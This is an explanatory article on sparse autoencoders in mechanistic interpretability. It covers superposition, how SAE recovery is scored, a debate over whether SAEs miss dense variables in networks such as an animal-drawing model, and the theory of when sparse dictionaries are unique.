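# When sparse autoencoders miss a system's true variables because they are few and dense

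## Sparse autoencoders and the assumption of sparsity

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to try to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to decades of earlier work on sparse coding and dictionary learning. Its best-known uses are on language models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied it to a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million components on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

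Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assume that a system has a great many variables, each inactive on nearly every input. That is a reasonable guess about language. It seems less reasonable for a network that follows a board game, which may only need to track 64 squares, many of them occupied at any moment, or for a system controlled by a few switches. Researchers disagree about what an SAE finds in such systems and how much the answer matters for language models.

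### Activations, directions and superposition

For each input, a network layer produces a list of numbers, its activation. The length of the list is the layer's width, so an activation is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A common working hypothesis holds that the variables in a network's computation correspond to directions in this space. Bricken and colleagues write an activation x as

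x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a direction of length 1, each f is the strength of one variable on this input, and b is a constant offset. If "the text is in French" has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) in a layer of width 3, then French text at strength 2 adds (1.2, 1.6, 0) to the activation.

A true variable is a quantity that the computation uses, as known from the system's construction or shown by intervening on it. Papers tend to use "feature" for both true variables and whatever an SAE finds, which hides the difference between them.

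*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows that a small network can represent more variables when they are sparser. The network compresses five variables into two numbers, h = Wx, and is trained to reconstruct all five with x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is one variable's direction in the plane. Each variable is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, and the training loss weights some variables more heavily than others. When the variables are dense, the trained network represents the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At S = 0.8 it keeps four, arranged as two pairs that point in opposite directions. At S = 0.9 it keeps all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

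The pentagon is an example of superposition, in which a system represents more variables than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. This works as long as only one variable is active at a time. In a regular pentagon with one variable active at strength 1, the reading is 1 along that variable's direction, 0.31 along those of its two neighbours and −0.81 along the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a negative bias removes the 0.31s but also understates the active variable. If the first and third variables are both active at strength 1, they add up to a point exactly on the second one's direction, at strength 0.62, and no decoder can distinguish that point from the second variable active alone at 0.62. When each of the five variables is independently active on a tenth of inputs, two or more are active together on about 8% of inputs, compared with 81% when each is active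 on half.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out a still smaller case in full, with two independent on-off variables, each on with probability p, and a single dimension. One option stores the first variable and always reads the second as off, for an expected squared error of p. The other option, superposition, stores them in opposite directions, as h = f₁ − f₂, and reads them back with a ReLU for each sign. This fails only when both are on, because they cancel, so its expected error is 2p². Superposition therefore has the lower error when p is below one half. This threshold falls to one third if the first option reads the dropped variable at its average value instead of at zero, but with either decoder, superposition has the lower error only when the variables are rare enough.

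All of this assumes that the network has fewer dimensions than variables. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, reran the toy model with 20 dimensions and varied both the number of variables and their sparsity. With 20 variables, each ended up with its own dimension at every sparsity from 0 to 99%. With 40 or more variables, none had its own dimension once sparsity reached 80%. In the 20-variable control, about 82% of the variables at first seemed to share dimensions at 99% sparsity, but the sharing vanished when Bal increased training from 1,500 steps to 8,000. A network has few chances to learn rare variables, so an undertrained one can look superposed even when it has enough dimensions for every variable.

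Assuming that variables are rare and unrelated is also a simplification. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained similar networks on which words occur together in Wikipedia text and found that overlap between related words can help reconstruction. For example, "December" helps restore "Christmas". In their synthetic version, with twelve variables correlated in a circle, a very narrow layer kept the circular arrangement, a wider one arranged the variables in opposite pairs, and one with twelve dimensions had no overlap.

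Elhage and colleagues chose sparse variables because most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. They also assumed that a network has many more useful variables than neurons. Both are sensible assumptions about vision and language, and SAEs make the same assumptions.

### How the autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a longer list z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from z:

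z = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices, and a and b are offsets. Each latent has one entry in z and one column in D. The columns of D are the learned directions, and together they form the dictionary. The dictionary size is the number of latents, which is usually much larger than the layer's width. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

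Training minimises a sum of two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the total activation of the latents multiplied by the constant λ. The columns of D must have length 1, because otherwise training could halve every z, double every column, and so halve the penalty without changing the output.

This loss rewards sparse descriptions of the network's activations and has no term for the network's computation. The argument for using it is that, under superposition, the sparse description should be the true one. Bricken and colleagues explain that when there are more directions than dimensions, the encoder has to recover many strengths from fewer numbers. This is impossible in general and becomes possible only because few of the strengths are nonzero. They considered stronger, iterative methods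 but decided against them, partly because they worried that such methods might recover variables the network itself could not access.

The L1 penalty is known to push every activation below its best value, because it penalizes how strongly a latent activates as well as whether it activates at all. Bal measured this effect by keeping the same latents active and refitting only their strengths. The refit raised the activations of an L1-trained SAE by 22.5% and left those of the main alternative almost unchanged.

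That alternative is the TopK SAE, which Gao and colleagues brought into wide use. The encoder computes all its latents, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the squared error, with no penalty. Some versions apply a ReLU before selecting the k largest, as *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) does for vision models. Gao and colleagues report that the ReLU makes no visible difference to training at reasonable values of k.

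L0 and density both measure sparsity. L0 is the average number of latents active per input. A TopK SAE fixes it in advance at k, while an L1 SAE controls it only indirectly, through λ. Density is the fraction of inputs on which a given latent or true variable is active. L0 is the sum of all the latents' densities. Likewise, the average number of true variables active at once is the sum of their densities, so if 64 variables are each active on half of inputs, an average of 32 are active at once, however wide the layer is.

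Good reconstruction at low L0 does not show that an SAE has found any structure in the activations. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by placing a latent at every point, even though such a dictionary would have no structure. At the other extreme, as L0 approaches the layer's width, reconstruction becomes trivial and the latents become dense.

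### Few, dense and non-superposed

Three properties separate the awkward systems from the ones that SAEs were meant for, and discussions often run them together.

A system's variables are few if there are fewer of them than the layer has dimensions, as with eight switches in a layer of width 64. Having few variables doesn't determine how the network arranges them. Bal's undertrained network had a dimension available for each variable, but its variables still shared dimensions.

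Variables are dense if each is active on a large share of inputs. A switch that is on half the time is dense, however many other variables the system has. Even a system with many more variables than dimensions can contain dense ones. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds an artificial test set with 16,384 variables in 768 dimensions. On an average input, 34 of the variables are active, and the most frequent one has a base rate of 40%. Conversely, a system with enough dimensions for all its variables can have sparse ones, as Bal's 20 variables in 20 dimensions were when each was zero 99% of the time.

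"Non-superposed" is the hardest of the three to pin down because some definitions of superposition are stricter than others. Elhage and colleagues count a representation as superposed when WᵀW has no inverse, which means that at least one variable's direction is a weighted sum of the others. Prieto and colleagues require only that each direction overlap with at least one other and that a decoder can still recover the values. Two variables whose directions are 60° apart in a three-dimensional layer are superposed under the second definition but not the first. The first definition fits the question here better because, when no direction is a weighted sum of the others, a linear map can recover every variable exactly, however many are active.

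When variables are not in superposition, each may have its own neuron or only its own direction. If two variables f and g sit on two neurons, one each, rotating the plane by 45° changes the neurons' activations to (f − g)/√2 and (f + g)/√2. Each neuron now responds to both variables, but the variables' directions remain perpendicular, and rotating back recovers f and g exactly. Shi and colleagues use this example to show that mixed neurons do not prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues make a related point with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive inputs, each followed by a different next word. The loss is lower when the neuron fires for two of the inputs (about 0.7) than when it fires for only one (about 0.8), so the neuron ends up mixed even though nothing forced the network to store extra directions. Whether variables have their own neurons or only their own directions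 could matter for an SAE. If each variable already has its own neuron, the right dictionary is the list of neurons, and anyone can check whether training finds it.

### Scoring what an SAE recovers

Scoring an SAE requires ground truth, which is independent knowledge of the true variables. Researchers get it by generating the data themselves, as in the first SAE recovery experiments in 2022, or by studying a network whose task determines what it must track, such as the squares of a game board. They can then compare the SAE's features with the true variables in three ways, which can give conflicting results.

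The first measure is the angle between a learned direction and a true one. Researchers report it as a cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair latents with true variables one to one, choosing the pairs that maximize total similarity, and average the cosines, ignoring sign. Bal counts a variable as recovered when its best match reaches 0.90. Intermediate scores can be misleading. A latent that points midway between two perpendicular variables has a cosine of 0.71 with each, far above what chance would produce in a layer of several hundred dimensions, but it is a composed latent, which represents a combination of the variables rather than either one.

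The second comparison treats a latent as a detector of a variable. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the variable is active, recall is the share of the variable's active inputs on which the latent fires, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose two independent switches are each on half the time, and a composed latent fires only when both are on. As a detector of the first switch, this latent has precision 1, recall 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. A latent that fires on every input, and so carries no information, also gets 0.67 for a variable with density one half, but only 0.02 for a variable with density 1%. Because an uninformative latent can score high on dense variables, any F1 reported for them needs this baseline beside it.

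On the artificial test set, the best SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained reached a mean F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained with labels to read a known variable from activations, reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent variables, so the activations did contain the information. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the SAEs, which had no labels and only 4,096 latents for 16,384 variables. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found on the same data that the angle score and the detection score (F1) need not peak at the same L0, because the angle score stays high at high L0 while F1 falls in most designs. Reconstruction error is a poor guide to either score. In Bal's toy setting, a TopK SAE with k = 4 matched all 22 of the variables that the network represented well. At k = 13, the reconstruction error was about 34 times smaller,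 but the SAE matched only 11% of those variables.

The third comparison is to intervene on a latent, by switching it off or pushing the activation along its direction, and check whether the output changes as it should if the latent were the variable. Bal did this for every variable that had passed the 0.90 threshold. Of the 22 matched latents, 2 never fired when their variable was present in a well-trained SAE, and 17 never did in a deliberately poor one, so switching them off had no effect. Some of these had cosines close to 1. The opposite pairs in the toy model explain part of this. A score that ignores sign counts one latent as matching both members of a pair, but the latent fires for only one of them. Pushing the activation backwards along that latent still moves the other variable, so the same latent can be useless for monitoring a variable but effective for changing it.

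Of the three, intervention gives the strongest evidence about what a network uses. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a variable on six levels, and a successful probe supports only a claim near the bottom, because a network may hold information it doesn't use. But the design of the intervention matters. Chanin examined two benchmark scores that measure how much probes degrade when latents are switched off, and both tracked ground truth poorly. One ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

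A wide layer that tracks the squares of a board may have variables that are few, dense and non-superposed. If an SAE scores badly there, we can't tell from the score alone which property caused the bad result, or whether the training settings did. Which of these properties make an SAE return something other than the true variables?

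## Why a sparse dictionary may miss a network's own variables, and why large models may differ

The two main answers come from an online exchange among interpretability researchers in January 2024. One participant argued that an SAE tends to miss the variables a network computes with, because the most useful variables are dense. Another agreed about networks that do a single thing, but thought large language models were different because they can do many things and do only a few at once.

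### A network that draws animals

The critic imagined a network that draws whatever animal a user asks for. Its first thirty layers reduce the request to fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and length of tail. The next thirty layers apply geometric procedures to those numbers to produce a picture. A giraffe is one setting of the fifty numbers, and nothing in these later layers deals specifically with giraffes.

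Suppose someone trains an SAE on a layer in the second half, using requests for thousands of different animals. The critic expected to see latents for "giraffe" and "elephant" and, in a larger dictionary, "fat giraffe". These composed latents would look excellent, since the giraffe latent fires only on giraffes. The layer holds fifty variables that need only fifty dimensions, but a researcher might well conclude from the latents that it holds thousands of animals in superposition. The latents would also match the variables poorly. If the fifty directions are perpendicular and a giraffe has all fifty variables at about equal strength, the giraffe direction has a cosine of only 1/√50, or 0.14, with each of them.

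An intervention would reveal the mistake. If someone sets the fifty numbers by hand to the values for a unicorn, the network draws a unicorn, which a stored list of animals couldn't do, even though the training data had no unicorns and the first thirty layers never learned to produce those values. The test is slightly weaker evidence against the SAE because, with enough animals in the dictionary, some weighted sum of them will also equal the unicorn's values. But the animal latents don't explain why that sum should produce a horse with a horn.

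### Why useful variables tend to be dense

The critic argued that, in general, a good summary uses variables that can take any combination of values. Temperature and volume summarize a gas well partly because knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. They are also never "off". A network can describe a very large number of situations with a few such variables.

Sparsity limits how much information a few variables can carry. Fifty independent switches that are each on half the time have 2⁵⁰ equally likely settings, about a million billion, and carry 50 bits of information. If each switch is on only 1% of the time, they carry about 4 bits, and all fifty are off on 61% of inputs, so they can't be used to distinguish those inputs from each other. A network that has only a few variables to summarise a complicated world therefore needs dense ones.

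The critic also argued that sparse variables are partly redundant, because knowing one gives you information about the others. This holds for animal names, since a giraffe can't be an elephant, but two rare variables can also be independent. In that case neither is redundant, although each carries little information. The argument therefore applies to systems with few variables, and doesn't show that sparse variables are a disadvantage in a network with many.

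If the critic is right, an SAE finds clusters in the world that happen to be preserved in the activations. For example, a vision network might have the variables "tree" and "size". Bushes, firs and houses would then be at different places in a plane, and an SAE could give each its own latent. As the dictionary grew, it could split the bushes by species. People have concepts for all of these things, so the latents would be easy to interpret, whether or not the network uses them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) gives this worry some support, finding that common quality scores for SAEs often fail to distinguish a trained language model from one with random weights.

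Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) took up this first view with a smaller example in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. A network represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could learn "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", with two active on every input, or the four coloured shapes, with one active on every input. They expect it to learn the coloured shapes because that dictionary is sparser. In their terms, the SAE would then have found features of the activations instead of features of the model.

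A reader objected that little is lost, because "red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red, and adding up the effects of the two latents gives the effect of redness. One author replied that the same defence applies to raw neurons, since they also contain all the information, and that the purpose of a decomposition is to piece the model's variables together. The objection is fair for two colours and two shapes, but the reply seems right for the drawing network, where finding the effect of tail length would mean combining the effects of thousands of animal latents.

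Chughtai and Bushnaq also concede that SAEs don't always learn combinations. Suppose an input can have three colours and three shapes at once. A dictionary of coloured shapes then needs nine active latents to cover every pairing, while a dictionary of separate colours and shapes needs six, so a well-tuned SAE will learn the separate ones. With two of each, the counts are equal. The prediction of composed latents is therefore strongest where each group of variables has exactly one active member, as with the colour of a single object. Chughtai and Bushnaq add that even when the SAE learns separate colours and shapes because they are sparser, this doesn't prove that the network uses them.

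### Many tasks, few at a time

The second participant thought the drawing network was a poor guide to language models. The drawing network performs the same task on every input and needs only fifty numbers to do it. A language model can perform a huge number of tasks, but it performs roughly one on any given input. Each task may have its own small set of variables that combine as freely as furriness and tail length do. A complete list of the variables for every task would be far longer than the layer's width, and longer than any practical dictionary.

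Giving every variable on that list its own dimension would also be wasteful. Most of the space would represent situations that never arise, such as drawing an animal of a certain height while writing a Latin sentence in the subjunctive and completing a piece of Rust code. Superposition lets the network use the same dimensions for different tasks.

Suppose that a model has 1,000 equally common tasks with fifty variables each, and that every input involves one task. At most fifty of the 50,000 variables are then active at once. Tail length may be active on every input about animals, but its density over the whole data is at most 0.1%. So the variables are dense within a task but sparse overall, and an SAE trained on all the data is being used as designed, to find many rare variables. The case for SAEs in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) rests on the same premise,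 that there are many concepts overall but few in any one input.

### What a limited dictionary can hold

Sparse tasks alone do not answer the critic's objection. On inputs about animals, however rare, one giraffe latent is still sparser than fifty latents for the animal's attributes. The second participant accepted this but said that limited dictionary size pushes the other way. If the SAE uses 1,000 latents for animals, it has fewer left for everything else, so fifty latents that fire together may be the better choice. Across 1,000 such tasks, the separate variables take 50,000 latents, while their combinations take a million.

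A smaller example shows when this works. Ten equally common tasks each have four switches of their own, and each switch is on half the time during its task. Using one latent per switch takes 40 latents, while using one per combination of a task's switches takes 150, or 15 per task, excluding the case where all four are off.

An SAE with 40 latents can represent every switch. If it represents combinations instead, it can cover only two tasks and part of a third, leaving out the other seven, so separate switches are much the better choice. An SAE with 150 latents can represent every combination, with at most one latent active at a time, compared with an average of two for separate switches. It reconstructs the activations just as well and is sparser, so the SAE's objective now favors combinations over the true variables. The second participant conceded this for a single task, where a large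 dictionary has nothing else to represent with its latents.

Language may contain so many rare tasks that the SAE always has another switch to represent. Whether it uses a spare latent for one then depends on how common the tasks are. Suppose the loss increases by 0.1 for each active latent and by 1 for each active switch that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Using the latent for an uncovered switch in a rare task lowers the loss by an average of 0.45 per input of that task, because the switch is on half the time and reconstructing it lowers the loss by 0.9 each time. The latent could instead represent two switches being on together in a common task whose switches already have latents. This would remove one active latent on a quarter of that task's inputs, lowering the loss by an average of 0.025 per input. The combination therefore lowers the total loss more when the common task is more than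 18 times as frequent as the rare one. If each active latent adds only 0.01 to the loss, the ratio rises to about 200.

Frequencies in language differ by much more than that. If the frequency of tasks is inversely proportional to their rank, as word frequency roughly is, the most common task is 18 times as frequent as the eighteenth. The dictionary budget thus protects the variables of rare tasks much better than those of common tasks, which are the densest.

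Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a general version of this trade. An SAE divides its N latents among the features in the data. Feature i occurs on a fraction pᵢ of inputs, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains on it when it has nᵢ latents. The best division minimises

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

An SAE needs only one latent for a feature that is either present or absent, so as it grows, it uses the extra latents for rarer features. But it can keep using more latents for a feature with several dimensions. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle, the loss kept falling as dozens of latents divided the circle into shorter and shorter arcs. They then simulated an SAE with 100 million latents on data whose most common feature behaved like this and whose other features each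 needed only one latent, and the SAE found only 3 million features.

Whether this happens in practice depends on two rates. In the model, pᵢ falls in proportion to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature falls in proportion to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, latents pile up on the common features. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions. One estimate of α, based on how quickly language models improve with size, is 0.07 to 0.34, though they call it highly speculative. With those numbers, β is smaller than α, so SAE latents would pile up on the common features.

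But the result changed when the features also varied in intensity, so that the points filled a thick shell instead of a surface. The loss then levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each sign. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic, though they don't claim to know which regime real SAEs are in. If the same thing happened in the drawing network, the SAE would learn about a hundred latents instead of one for each of thousands of animals, contrary to the critic's prediction. It still might not find furriness or tail length, because a round shell is the same in every direction and any fifty perpendicular directions describe it equally well.

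### Whether larger dictionaries return to the true variables

The critic expected larger dictionaries to give ever more specific latents, from "giraffe" to "fat giraffe". *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for the opposite. It proves that, under certain assumptions, SAEs of increasing size recover more and more of the true features, starting with the most common. As an analogy, someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might save a word by coining "sidewalktree". But describing a tree on its own would then take "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", which is no shorter than having separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

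They tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in every larger SAE. As the dictionary grew, latents for longer prefixes such as "ab" and "ap" partly replaced a latent for the prefix "a", and its detection score fell. The score rose again in still larger dictionaries. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many latents per input as the largest ones, so they suspect that too tight a limit on active latents causes much of the splitting.

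This counts against the idea that SAEs only become more specific as they grow. It is weaker evidence about what the networks compute, because SAEs of different sizes could also agree by finding the same clusters in the data. The proof also does not cover the critic's example. It assumes that only a few true features are active on any input, but the drawing network uses all fifty every time. It assumes that the strengths of the active features vary freely, which rules out switches because a given set of switches always produces the same point. Finally, it compares dictionaries under a fixed limit on active latents, equal to the number of true features active at once. Under that limit, using one latent for two switches together brings no reward for sparsity, whereas under a sparsity penalty it would.

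Other recent work questions the assumptions behind SAEs. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that every SAE design is biased towards concepts organised in a particular way. In their experiments, on data ranging from synthetic examples to real models' activations, SAEs systematically missed concepts that didn't fit, such as those that differ in how many dimensions they occupy. They doubt that any one design is best for everything. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) treat the link between sparsity and interpretability, and the superposition hypothesis, as unsettled.

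### Where the two views part

Both sides agree about a single task with a large dictionary. Their disagreement about language models turns on questions of fact:

- Do tasks share variables? The sparse-tasks reply works best if each task has its own. But a model might use one "size" variable for animals, houses and economies. If 200 of 1,000 equally common tasks use it, its density is 20%, and a variable for the tone of a text could be active almost everywhere.
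- How many tasks does the SAE's training data cover? Density depends on the inputs. Someone who trains an SAE only on requests for animals has recreated the drawing network's problem, whatever else the model can do.
- Are the variables switches or graded amounts? A few switches have a short list of combinations, which a dictionary can hold. Graded amounts have no such list, and the thick-shell experiments suggest that an SAE may then stop adding latents early.
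- How steeply do frequencies fall from common tasks to rare ones? The steeper the fall, the sooner an SAE gains more from combining common variables than from finding rare ones.
- Which variables do the later layers use? The critic stipulated that the drawing network works only with its fifty numbers. A language model may also store facts about giraffes, and a layer that looks up those facts has a use for "giraffe" as well as for the length of its tail.

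## Whether a system has one true set of variables

Both sides of that exchange assume that the drawing network's fifty numbers are its true variables, and that an SAE misses them if it returns something else. Some researchers doubt that it makes sense to fault an SAE for this. The same activations usually have several equally accurate descriptions, and on this view an SAE hasn't failed if it returns a different one from the researcher's.

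### One plane, two bases

Suppose a layer stores one variable along the horizontal axis of a plane and another along the vertical axis. When their strengths are 3 and 1, the activation is the point (3, 1). The two diagonals, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, are also perpendicular unit vectors, and the same point has strength 2.83 along the first and 1.41 along the second. Both pairs reproduce every activation exactly, as does any other perpendicular pair in the plane. When a toy experiment seemed to show SAEs learning combinations of variables, one reader objected that the experimenters had picked the axes themselves and that nothing in the SAE's training data showed which axes they had picked.

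Whether the objection works depends on how the data are distributed. If the two strengths are independent and follow the same Gaussian distribution (bell curve) around zero, the activations form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. No method can then recover the axes from the activations alone. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains that statisticians have known this problem for decades as factor rotation. But under suitable assumptions, if independent variables combine linearly, the data determine them up to their order and scale. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) treats Gaussian variables as the one important exception to this rule.

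Two independent switches that are each on half the time fall under the favourable rule. Their activations are the four corners of a square. If we measure along the square's diagonals instead of its sides, the first strength is 0, 0.71 or 1.41, and the second is nonzero exactly when the first is 0.71. So the diagonal strengths depend on each other, whereas the original switches are independent, which singles out the original axes. This argument relies on independence, not sparsity, so it works however dense the switches are. The objection therefore holds for round clouds but not for data in general.

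### Whether SAEs find canonical units

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SAEs trained on real language models find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic. A set is atomic if none of its features breaks down into others. The main tests used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small.

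The test of completeness, called stitching, inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the new latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Latents whose cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 fell below this threshold relative to the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart in the smallest SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3.

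Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in the smaller SAEs, which suggested they were combinations. Leask and colleagues tested this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions instead of activations. It described 49,152 directions using 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

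These results are evidence against the idea that a large enough SAE will find the right list of variables. They are much weaker evidence that GPT-2 has no such list, because a small dictionary would be incomplete even if there were one true set of variables. Like any SAE, the meta-SAE is trained to find sparse descriptions, so a neat decomposition of "Einstein" doesn't show that GPT-2 computes with the parts. The meta-SAE also leaves nearly half of the variance unexplained, and some of that variance may be specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

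### What later layers can settle

The main reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that a network uses its activations. In the round cloud example, suppose a later layer lights a lamp when the horizontal strength exceeds 1 and rings a bell when the vertical strength exceeds 1. Pushing the activation along the horizontal axis can affect only the lamp, while pushing it along a diagonal can affect both. Horizontal and vertical strengths give the same information about the activation as two diagonal strengths would, but only the horizontal and vertical description separates the causes of the lamp from the causes of the bell.

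A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the activation would change an output fastest. For the lamp it is always horizontal (or zero), and for the bell it is always vertical, so the gradients show the axes even though the cloud of activations does not. In the discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one reader used gradients to recover the right direction in a toy example. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that gradients contain structure the activations lack, but said their own attempts to train dictionaries on such information had been brittle.

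The reader who had defended latents for coloured shapes thought the question was moot, because networks don't compute with human concepts and interpretability should translate their computation into such concepts. That seems right if the goal is a readable account of what information is present. Which description is right matters more if someone wants to edit one variable without disturbing the others, or to predict what happens on a combination that isn't in the data.

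Some systems, however, have no preferred pair of directions. If the later layer used only the activation's distance from the origin, every rotation of the pair would work equally well, and the true variable would be that distance.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a formal theory of when a simple algorithm describes a network's computation. To test whether one does, researchers usually run the network on two inputs, copy the part of the activation that supposedly holds a variable from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. More than one answer can pass this test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 159 ways of matching two candidate algorithms to the neurons that passed perfectly, including some for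 each algorithm. Starting from the network instead, they found 85 parts that computed XOR on their own, with an average of 536 consistent readings as logic gates per part.

A single yes-or-no output puts few constraints on how a network computes it. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, at least up to four. This gives some reason to expect less ambiguity in a network that has to track 64 squares, though nobody can enumerate the explanations at that size.

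The test must also limit how a variable can be encoded in the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map between them is complicated enough. In their experiments, such maps scored 100% on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. Allowing only linear maps removes this problem but assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. Even with linear maps, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that replacing part of an activation can produce the expected change in behaviour and still give a false picture of how the network normally produces that behaviour.

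### When sparse codes are unique

Mathematicians have studied a simpler version of this question for decades. They assume that the activations are sums of a few directions from some dictionary, and ask whether any other dictionary also fits. The list of the directions' strengths in one activation is called its code. The theorems cover two separate questions: whether an activation determines its code when the dictionary is known, and whether a set of activations determines the dictionary.

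Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give the condition for codes to be unique when the dictionary is known. For every code with at most k active entries to produce a different activation, every set of 2k directions must be linearly independent. A layer of width n has at most n independent directions, so k can be at most n/2. For the pentagon of five variables in two dimensions, the limit is one active variable. If 64 switches shared 48 dimensions, uniqueness would be guaranteed for at most 24 active switches, but an average of 32 would be active if each were on half the time.

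This limit does not apply when the variables are not in superposition, because a linear map can then recover all of them. For the systems with few, dense variables discussed here, the difficulty is finding the directions.

When the dictionary is unknown, these theorems rely on sparsity to rule out the alternatives. Hillar and Sommer prove that enough samples with at most k active variables determine the dictionary, up to the order and scale of its directions. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends this kind of result to noisy data. One version of Hillar and Sommer's result assumes k + 1 random samples for every possible set of k active variables. For 64 variables, that is about 167,000 samples when three are active at once and about 6 × 10¹⁹ when 32 are.

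Later results need far fewer samples when there is no superposition. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, show that on the order of n log n samples are enough for n variables if each variable's density is below a certain constant. A mixture of two variables is nonzero almost everywhere that either one is, so the variables themselves are the sparsest quantities in the data. Their algorithm is guaranteed to find the variables only at much lower densities, with around √n active at once. For 64 variables that is about eight, up to a constant factor.

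Cohen and Gillis (2018) prove in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* that the dictionary can be unique even if only 10% of the strengths are zero, with a number of samples proportional to the number of variables. So the theorems can cover some dense variables. But every sample must contain some zeros, and the samples must be well spread over the subspaces that the directions span. The drawing network fails the first requirement because all fifty of its numbers are active for every animal.

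Switches can fail the second. Take two independent switches that are each on with probability p, and replace the second switch's direction with one for "both on". The new pair describes the second switch alone as "both on" minus the first. The average number of active entries is

- 2p with the true pair
- 3p − 2p² with the new pair

The true pair is sparser when p is below one half, the two pairs tie at one half, and the wrong pair is sparser above it. If the strengths varied freely instead, "both on" would no longer be a single direction, so the wrong pair would need 3p − p² active entries and the true pair would be sparser at every density below 1. An ordinary SAE can't make this exact replacement, because it requires subtraction and the SAE's latents can't have negative activations. Still, the example shows why theorems about graded strengths don't carry over to switches. Spielman and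 colleagues also assume that strengths are positive and negative equally often, which excludes on-off variables.

These theorems concern the sparsest description, which training may not find. Wu and Yu (2015), in *Local Identifiability of l_1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, study the L1 objective that many SAEs use. They show that the closer the true dictionary's directions are to perpendicular, the more variables can be active while that dictionary remains a local minimum. This is encouraging for variables without superposition, but training may not stop at that minimum, and a wrong dictionary may score better.

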